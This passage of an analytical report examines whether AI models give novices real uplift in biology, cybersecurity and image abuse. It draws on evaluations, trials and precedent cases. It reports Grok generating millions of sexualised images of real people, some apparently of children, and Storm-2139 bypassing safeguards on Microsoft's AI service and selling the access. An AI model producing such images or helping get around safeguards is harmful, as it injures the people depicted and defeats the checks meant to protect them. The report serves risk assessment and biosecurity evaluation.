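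The following month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of the exploratory biology tests in the card:

- Bio-Probe measures whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
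- EUREKA-Bench measures whether the model can invent and implement new methods in computational biology.
- A test by the company Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself.

These are sensible tests for the Critical threshold, which concerns novel threats and automation, but they provide little information about how well a model would help a novice. A model that is better at inventing methods may be no better at noticing that its user has left out an important fact.

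An outside assessment of Astra by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also concentrated on the model. SecureBio ran biology benchmarks on several versions, including one without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. The most consequential finding was that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests on one benchmark about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Refusal tests measure one part of accessibility, whether a user can get the help at all, but like other red-teaming they don't measure the rest.

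Google DeepMind also infers what people could do with a model's answers from the answers themselves. Its 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro relied on expert judgement to conclude that the model's information was accurate and occasionally usable, but generally not complete or detailed enough to significantly help low to medium resourced actors.

### Why companies test the model and not the novice

A low score for the model alone can be enough to show that it offers little uplift. If novices score 10% on a task with older tools and the model alone scores 15%, uplift can be at most 5 percentage points unless the novices add something of their own. If the model alone scores 90%, uplift could be anywhere from 80 points to negative, as in the medical study. Tests of raw skill were therefore well suited to clearing the weaker models of a few years ago, but they are much less useful for judging models that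 now score highly on most of the questions.

Every model covered by OpenAI's framework goes through automated tests with scores fixed in advance. If a model stays below those scores, OpenAI's internal safety group can conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold and recommend nothing further. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for "deep dives", which may include wet laboratory studies. OpenAI can therefore decide whether a model has reached a threshold about novices without running a trial with novices.

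OpenAI gives two main reasons for this approach. It releases better models more often than before, so it needs tests that it can repeat quickly. It also wants to approximate the most that attackers could get out of a model, so it uses the "best presently-available scaffolds" and a version that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may find better techniques after release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities among the elements that developers' policies share.

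Limited time before a release seriously constrains testing. SecureBio received access to Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Eighteen days is enough to run benchmarks, but hardly enough to recruit novices and follow them through weeks of laboratory work. NIST adds in a draft that imitating attackers realistically may be dangerous or unethical, and that developers may lack the expertise to do it. But it also warns that cheap early benchmarks can suggest dangers that more realistic tests don't confirm.

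These reasons justify running raw-skill tests first and explain why companies act before they have proof, but they don't make a model's score evidence about novices. The current High ratings for biology are better understood as decisions to assume that novices could get the help than as measurements showing that they can. If the assumption is wrong, the error is usually on the safe side, though legitimate researchers lose some access. The greater weakness of relying on it is that nobody learns how quickly the models are becoming easier to use, or which barrier a safeguard most needs to protect.

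CSIS recommends that American agencies and independent experts develop more direct tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. Each threshold could then rest on results from the people it describes. These tests would be slow, so they would probably work better as a regular check on the fast tests than as a requirement for every release.

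## Has easier access to an existing capability increased harm before?

Easier access has contributed to large-scale harm at least once, when people used the chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualised images around New Year 2026. But several other things changed at the same time, and in other cases the evidence is weaker or suggests the opposite. These precedents matter because costly trials with novices would be hard to justify if easy interfaces had never made much difference. The most useful cases are those where an existing capability became simpler to use, because raw skill stays roughly constant while accessibility rises.

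### Firesheep

In 2010 many large websites encrypted a user's password but little of the traffic after login. They recognised a logged-in user by a cookie, a small file that the browser sent with each request. Someone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and take over the account. Security researchers had been discussing this weakness since at least 2003, and programmers published tools for exploiting it in 2007, 2008 and 2009. Butler recalls in *Firesheep, a day later* that these tools attracted some media attention but little changed afterwards, and that mostly hackers and other technically skilled people used them.

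Butler, a software developer in Seattle, released Firesheep in October 2010. By his own account, the Firefox extension did the same thing as the older tools "but with a simpler user interface". People downloaded it more than 129,000 times in just over a day. The Harvard Crimson (2010) reported at least 700,000 downloads by 12 November, and NDTV's *New hacking tools pose bigger threats to Wi-Fi users* reported more than a million after three months, including one by its reporter, who claimed no great skill with computers.

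These figures count downloads, not hijacked accounts. Many people probably downloaded Firesheep out of curiosity or to check their own security. It also didn't work for everyone. Krebs on Security (2010) described a test on three computers in which Firesheep caught only the logins made on the computer running it. One reader replied that it had worked immediately in a coffee shop, and the security researcher Robert Graham explained that the result depended partly on the computer's wireless hardware. The simple interface removed the need for expertise only for people who had a suitable computer.

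Butler wanted to push websites into encrypting everything, and some moved quickly. According to Butler and Gallagher's *Firesheep, three weeks later*, GitHub, Dropbox and two smaller services took steps to protect their users within three weeks of Firesheep's release, and Hotmail announced optional encryption. Facebook added the option on 26 January 2011 (Rice, 2011, *Building More Secure Applications for Users*), and Twitter did the same on 15 March (Twitter, 2011). Twitter turned encryption on for everyone in 2012, but Facebook took until July 2013, 33 months after Firesheep appeared.

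Firesheep wasn't the only reason for these changes. Dark Reading's *Facebook boosts security with SSL encryption* notes that Google had made encryption compulsory for Gmail in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep, after finding that it needed no extra hardware, so protection had become cheap. In a blog post about Facebook's decision, York mentioned both Firesheep and the Tunisian government's theft of account passwords as background. Publicity mattered too, since Firesheep was briefly one of the ten fastest-rising Google searches in the United States. The effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of ease of use, because older tools for the same attack had never become so famous.

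Facebook's figures for encryption show more clearly how much a small effort can matter, although they concern a free protection rather than an attack. According to Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013), about 35% of users turned encryption on during the two years when they had to find the setting themselves. After Facebook made encryption the default, it covered virtually all traffic to the main website. The comparison isn't perfect, because Facebook had also made encrypted connections faster in the meantime, and a default removes the decision as well as the effort.

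Firesheep shows that a simple interface can make an old attack available to far more people. It is poor evidence about the number of attacks, and it may have reduced account hijacking in the long run by leading websites to adopt encryption sooner. That benefit depended on websites being able to fix the vulnerability themselves, which is not possible for every dangerous capability.

### Grok's image editing

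People could already make fake sexual images of real people before Grok offered image editing on X. Solaiman and colleagues had pointed to apps that put a purpose-built interface on an image model and were used to make sexual images without consent, including images by and of minors. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

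Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that X introduced an "edit image" button in late December 2025 and that many complaints soon followed. Users could also tag Grok under someone else's post and ask it to change the picture, and the result appeared in the same thread, according to Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI flooding X*. They didn't have to find a specialist website or learn any software, and the altered picture reached an audience as soon as Grok posted it.

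Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, a fourteenfold increase. These totals include harmless images, so Conger and colleagues used two AI models to identify the sexualised ones among 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats the CCDH count. Two other groups looked at smaller parts of the traffic. Computer Weekly reported a study by the research organisation AI Forensics, and Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cited an estimate by the detection company Copyleaks.

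| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3.0 million (65%) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of children | About 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |
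| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it observed | About one a minute |

The estimates vary partly because they use different definitions. CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or determine whether anyone had consented. On 31 December, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, which would count under CCDH's definition. Copyleaks tried to count only non-consensual images and called its estimate conservative.

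The figure for children is the least certain. CCDH scaled it up from 101 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and it covers a broader category than child sexual abuse images, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

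There are no equivalent counts for the period before the surge, but the total numbers of images give a minimum for the increase. Even if every image Grok posted in the earlier nine days had been a sexualised image of a woman, the New York Times estimate would still mean the number rose almost sixfold. The real increase was probably much larger. Some of the new images may have replaced ones that people would have made elsewhere, but this can't account for much of the rise unless older tools were producing images on a similar scale.

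The interface's share of the increase is harder to estimate. Conger and colleagues date the explosion of interest to Musk's post of 31 December. If the button was already available for some of the preceding days, it did not set off the surge by itself. People probably learned from the publicity what Grok would do, and the interface let them try it within seconds. Reach also changed, because a public reply on X could humiliate someone in front of a larger audience than a file on an obscure forum could. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said earlier tools lacked the combination of distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform.

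Weak safeguards were another cause. A simple button would have produced far fewer images if the model behind it had refused these requests. Refusals also affect accessibility, but they are separate from the interface. In mid-January X said it would block requests for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

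The closest evidence to a natural experiment comes from a change in price. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Futurism reported that the editing feature could still undress people on command, so the cost and trouble of subscribing probably explain some of the fall. Paying users may also have worried about being easier to identify, and governments had already started investigations. Grok's separate website remained free, so some users may have moved there, where outsiders couldn't count their images. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem had continued.

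Regulators have not yet determined what went wrong. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an inquiry on 12 January that was still open in October, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom was examining, among other things, whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, which could have covered a new feature like this one. On 14 October it narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission has its own investigation, and an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect at the start of December 2026.

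Of the cases considered here, Grok is the strongest evidence that accessibility matters, but it is also an unusually favourable case. The harm was complete once the picture appeared. Users didn't have to judge a technical answer or do any physical work, so an easy interface removed almost every obstacle. By contrast, a novice who gets a good answer about a biological weapon still has most of the work left to do.

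### Low-skilled intruders with AI

Recent computer intrusions involve much more technical work than altering a photograph. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes a theft of hundreds of millions of Mexican government records that came to light in February 2026. A small group of hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to find weaknesses, get past defences and build tools. Researchers stressed that the group had no state backing and was unskilled compared with other attackers.

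The "relatively unskilled" hackers did show some knowledge of cybersecurity, so they resemble the trained people in the middle of the population argument more than complete beginners. They carried out a large theft with AI, but without a control group, the case doesn't show how much uplift the AI gave them.

Raw skill also changed. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) tested leading models on 100 prompts written the way an attacker might ask an assistant for help. The models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from this kind of use to be moderate. At that time, using a model in an attack took moderate technical expertise. Models have improved a great deal since then, so better answers could explain a successful attack in 2026 as much as easier access could.

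Industry statistics have a different weakness. Neves cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attacks by adversaries using AI rose by 89% in 2025. The number of these attacks can rise without any increase in total crime. For example, if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a year and use AI in 100 of them, that 100 could rise to 189 because more of the same criminals take up AI, with no change in the total. The statistic shows that more attackers use AI, but to show that AI had created new attackers, we would need to know who they were and what they had done before.

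Neves also reports that the intelligence company Flashpoint saw discussions of malicious uses of AI rise by 1,500% between November and December 2025. This is even weaker evidence because it only measures discussion, and a single event or a change in what Flashpoint monitored may explain much of such a large jump in one month.

Criminal services complicate the question. A group known as Storm-2139 used exposed login details to get into Microsoft's AI service, bypassed its safeguards, and sold the access with detailed instructions for making intimate images of celebrities. Once the group had done the difficult part, its customers needed little more than money. When a low-skilled person commits a crime this way, the capability may come from the seller as much as from the model. A trial that gave novices only an ordinary chatbot would not measure this route, and a crime report that attributed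 the crime entirely to AI would be misleading.

Neves finds that extremists still use AI much less skilfully and widely than cybercriminals, although some extremists share advice about it and split the cost of subscriptions. Both groups can open the same chatbots, so the difference must come from something other than the interface, such as motives, technical background or contacts with people who sell tools.

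### Phishing after ChatGPT

Phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money, is a useful test because convincing messages quickly became easy for almost anyone to write. Writing fluently in a foreign language had been a real obstacle for some criminals before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If writing had been the main constraint, reported phishing should have risen sharply in 2023.

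Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no clear sign that easier access had increased harm. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. The number of attacks it observed then seemed to stay stable.

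The Freenom episode suggests that the supply of free domain names limited the number of attacks more than the ability to write messages did. Phishers need websites, ways to send messages and ways to collect what they steal, and a chatbot supplies little of this. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately make their messages look suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. Better writing wouldn't help those scammers.

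The flat totals don't prove that AI made no difference. Freenom closed only four months after ChatGPT appeared, which could have hidden an increase. Totals also don't measure how well each message works. If AI doubled the share of recipients who fell for a message, the damage could double while the number of messages stayed the same. Better messages might also be harder for victims to recognise and report. Criminals may also have been slow to change their habits, in which case the increase would come later.

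These counts end in 2024, so they support only the claim that making phishing messages easier to write did not produce a clear surge in reported phishing soon after ChatGPT appeared. We can't tell from them whether the same is true of the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026, which can also research victims and hold long conversations. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would lead to 20% more phishing attempts. That may still be right, but what happened in 2023 doesn't support it.

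### Separating the interface from other causes

The Grok and phishing cases both involved a cheap, highly publicized tool that almost anyone could operate, but only Grok led to an obvious jump in the counts. The most likely reason is that Grok did the whole task, including publication, while ChatGPT made only one part of phishing easier. This fits the earlier argument that easier access greatly raises the chance of success only when it removes the obstacle that is stopping people. Two cases can't establish that as a rule, especially since researchers could count Grok's images on a public website, while the phishing figures rely on what victims chose to report.

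The choice of cases also favours the idea that ease of use is dangerous. Firesheep and Grok are well known because so many people used them. A simple interface that hardly anyone misuses gets little press coverage, and nobody counts misuse before and after its release. A fair estimate would need a list of interface changes chosen without knowing what happened next.

Companies could produce better evidence from the gradual releases they already use. Facebook, for example, introduced its encryption option to users over several weeks. If a platform first gave a new editing button to a random tenth of its users, it could compare misuse in that group with misuse among everyone else. Publicity, prices and laws would affect both groups in much the same way, so any difference would mostly come from the button. The platform would have to watch closely and be ready to withdraw the feature, and it would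 miss any harm that people caused after moving to other platforms.

This method works only for misuse that happens often enough to measure. Biological weapons attacks are so rare that researchers would almost certainly see none in either group during a staged release, even if the model had made them easier. For those dangers, evidence about what novices can do has to come from trials on safer tasks that require similar skills.

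## How much of a model's skill reaches a novice in on-screen tasks?

Novices who use AI on difficult biology questions do much better than novices with only the internet, but usually worse than the best model alone. On everyday medical questions, AI gave members of the public no measurable help, and in the largest cybersecurity trial described here, most of its effects were not statistically significant. All these tasks are on-screen, so the results concern how well people ask for help and judge the answers, not whether they could do physical work.

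### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants counted as novices if they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

Ten of the participants, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered written questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, which helps separate the effect of AI from differences in ability. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to do long coding tasks with or without AI, and each typically completed only one task.

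Participants with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also put one question an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the internet and writes reports. Participants without AI could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the written questions to 13 hours for the longest coding task. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

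After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%.

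The difference between the two ratios is modest here but grows as accuracy rises. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have taken them to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high. Because 4.16 is an odds ratio, it also can't be compared with the 2.53 that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4, which is a ratio of scores. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27% when starting from 5%.

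Even with AI, novices got most answers wrong, partly because the scoring was strict. In three of the sets, a question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no others. When Zhang and colleagues gave credit for nearly right answers, the participants with AI still did better at every half-hourly check.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a large effect on a written task too. Non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for viral recovery than those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

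### The accessibility gap in each task set

Zhang and colleagues also tested models alone on the written questions, with a single prompt and no worked examples. The table uses their results, except for the solo scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which come from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The gap for that test is approximate because the novices attempted only 60 of its 322 questions. A dash means there is no exact figure.

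| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Model alone | Accessibility gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3); 37.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | About 16; about 10 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) | −0.2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) | 23.9 |
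| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) | 18.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best); 10.7% (average) | −6.7; −17.1 |

On the virology test, o3 alone scored 38.7 points higher than novices without AI. Access to AI raised novices' scores by 22.6 points, or about 58% of o3's lead. The share is about 70% when measured against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that participants messaged most. On the human pathogen test, access to AI raised novices' scores by the average model's full lead.

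The human pathogen result looks better for novices partly because it compares them with the models' average score. The best model must have scored at least as high as the average, so the gap between it and the novices was probably above zero. Refusals may also have lowered the average. SecureBio has found that Claude Opus 4 refuses more than 90% of the questions in this set, so the average understates what the models know if it includes that model and counts refusals as wrong answers. The best model's score is the better baseline for measuring how much help was available, while the average is closer to what a novice would get by picking a model at random.

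Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, is the only benchmark where novices with AI clearly beat the best model's score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence is weak because the novices attempted only 18 questions from this set. Their score of 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers, and four would have given 22.2%, barely above the best model. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting data on this set early.

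Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. These results show that a novice with AI and plenty of time can match a specialist working quickly without it. Specialists could use the same models, so the results don't show that AI has made their knowledge worthless.

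The largest uplift was on a coding task called Fragment, where participants with AI scored 77.8% and those without it scored 16.7%. On another coding task, Evasion, both groups scored zero. On Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task, participants with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (53.4% against 58.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues think Long-Form Virology showed no uplift because they gave every participant the key research paper. If much of a model's value lies in finding and explaining the right source, giving everyone that source removes much of the model's advantage. This explanation is plausible, but one task can't confirm it. The task is also unsuitable for calculating an accessibility gap, because the models did not receive the paper, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for them, and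 the instructions for people left out a section that the models had to answer.

### Why the novices fell short of the models

A novice who pasted each written question into the best model and copied its answer would score about the same as the model. Where novices scored lower, they must have chosen a weaker model, asked in a way that produced a worse answer, or replaced a good answer with a bad one.

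There are signs of all three. About 80% of participants with AI asked a model for a direct answer at some point, but 83% described checking its answers, and 52% were unsure which model to believe when comparing answers. In one case, Claude and Gemini contradicted each other, and the participant had to settle it with outside research. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so Zhang and colleagues consider under-reliance a partial explanation. This is only a correlation, though, and people may have deferred more on questions where the models were right.

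Participants also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When those with AI reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Those without AI were right only about 35% of the time at that level of confidence, but they reported it less often. In a dangerous task, overconfidence might encourage someone to make an attempt, but it might also lead them to act on a mistake that a more cautious person would have caught.

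Some participants did not know what their tools could do. One wrote that language models were unhelpful for current information because they lacked internet access, although Deep Research was available for this purpose. Participants used it in only 37.5% of tasks. They may also have misjudged which kinds of help mattered. Only 12% rated finding errors as the models' most useful help, yet the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error was 37 percentage points higher with AI. The confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 67 points, and the estimate depends on a language model's reading of participants' notes.

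These gaps could be larger in a real project. Each written question specified exactly what to find out, and many also listed the possible answers. Someone planning their own project would have to work out what to ask, which was a major problem for participants in the medical study. The gaps could also be smaller, because a determined person could practise for months, while participants in the written tasks received an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a wet laboratory trial, raises the possibility that benchmarks overestimate how useful models are to untrained novices and that trials underestimate what more practised novices could do.

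The study's largest weakness is that ten people answered all the written questions, so one unusually careful or careless person could have changed the results for six task sets. The participants were also not all beginners in every relevant way. Some had experience writing prompts or testing language models, which probably increased the benefit they got from AI. One participant working without AI mentioned past work in a wet laboratory, which would make the comparison group stronger than a group of true novices. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, concludes that a model's capability does not determine risk by itself. The results support that, but they are too uneven to give a standard reduction for converting a model's score into a novice's.

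### Members of the public with medical questions

In the medical study described earlier, the models did better on their own, but the people using them did no better than the control group. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each model and 600 from the control group between August and October 2024. They did not exclude people with medical training.

Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Fewer than 44.2% of their users' responses were right, so the accessibility gap was more than 20 points for GPT-4o, more than 11 for Command R+ and more than 4 for Llama 3, though Llama 3's gap was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's 16-point advantage over Llama 3 brought its users no clear benefit, so it mostly widened the gap.

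The ranking of the models also depended on whether they were tested alone or with users. Alone, Llama 3 scored highest of the three at naming a relevant condition, at 99.2%, but its users did not name more relevant conditions than users of GPT-4o.

Some of the conversations show how this could happen. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited the model's replies. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second user, seeing only that answer, had little reason to doubt it. Other users did better, including one who seems to have held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it.

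AI helped in the biology study but not in the medical one, and this can't be only because ordinary people already know more about illness than about virology. The odds ratio that Bean and colleagues report implies that the control group named a relevant condition in fewer than half of cases. The models alone did so in 94.9%, a lead of more than 45 points, which is larger than o3's lead on the virology test.

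Any of the remaining differences between the studies could help explain their different results. Participants in the biology study had hours to work, while those in the medical study did a short paid task. The biology participants could also compare several newer models, and some had practiced writing prompts. Many of their questions listed possible answers to check, whereas the medical participants had to name conditions in their own words. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

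### What has changed with newer models

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, and no one appears to have repeated either study with 2026 models. Raw skill on the biology questions has risen since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 56.2% on the molecular biology test and 64.7% on the human pathogen test. It outscored every human expert who had taken these tests.

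On the human pathogen test, GPT-5.5's own score doesn't show how much the model would help novices. If novices using it still scored 41.3%, as they did with the older models, the accessibility gap would have grown from about zero to 23 points. If they matched the new model, the gap would still be zero, and uplift would have risen from 31 points to 54. A better model might narrow the gap by asking users for missing information or explaining its answers more clearly, or widen it by giving answers that novices find harder to check. Finding out which has happened would require another trial with novices.

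### Novices in cybersecurity

The closest equivalent in cybersecurity found much less uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for Britain's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and more technical people, some with a cybersecurity background. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a whole attack. Half the participants could use leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

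On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, and the share of technical participants by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimates of AI's uplift on chain completion were not statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that novices benefit more than people with some skill. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but this was not significant either, and the speed comparison leaves out everyone who failed.

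Novices benefited most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This could matter for the population argument even when few people finish, because a tool that gets beginners past a discouraging start may increase the number who make a serious attempt. Half of RAND's participants with AI had at least one request refused, so safeguards got in the way more often than in the biology study, where about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with them.

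Finishing a whole attack is hard for a beginner, so smaller tasks might reveal effects that a whole-attack test misses. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied how code written by mid-2025 models helps "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who take easy opportunities. They designed eight tasks such an attacker might realistically try, and examined whether models help with a harmful goal when the requests are broken into harmless-looking steps. Scoring each step separately could reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score for the whole attack would miss, though an attacker who gets one step further may still achieve nothing.

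People can also contribute something that the model lacks. *Beyond Automation* (2026) examines penetration testing, in which people look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. Participants with a language model performed better on average, and their own interventions affected how the attack progressed, which targets they chose and whether they caught mistaken results. They also strayed much more often into systems outside the agreed limits. A score for successful attacks would record the improvement but not these intrusions, which matter if an inexperienced user could cause unintended damage.

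RAND has since retested its challenges with newer models, but without novices. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models write and run code by themselves, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The earlier participants had almost never finished the harder chains, even with eight hours and a chatbot.

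That contrast is not an accessibility gap, because both the models and the people changed. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, which suggests that a novice could have written them. But the researchers ran the program themselves and stepped in when a process got stuck, and they acknowledge that some non-technical people would find it daunting to install. The challenges also had no defenders who might notice an attack and respond. The retest shows that a lack of skill in the models no longer prevents a novice from completing these exercises, but no one has measured how many novices could now complete them.

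## Why did AI help novices so little in the laboratory?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI completed a demanding series of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Wrong advice from the models was probably an important reason, at least on the task whose failures researchers have examined most closely. The novices' lack of practical skill and their clumsy use of the models may also have contributed, but the evidence for these causes is weaker than it first seemed. The cause matters for testing because clumsy use would be a failure of accessibility, whereas a model that gives bad advice even to a well-informed user lacks the raw skill its benchmark scores suggested.

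### Eight weeks with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours).

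*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that cannot replicate by itself. They treated three of the tasks, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production, as the core sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

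Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, people with AI did a little better on most single tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
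| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. Testing for a difference in either direction would have roughly doubled the P value. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant on the same one-sided test. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

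### What the trial could have missed

The trial lost much of its statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Only nine of the 153 participants did, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect many people expected, but poor evidence against a modest one.

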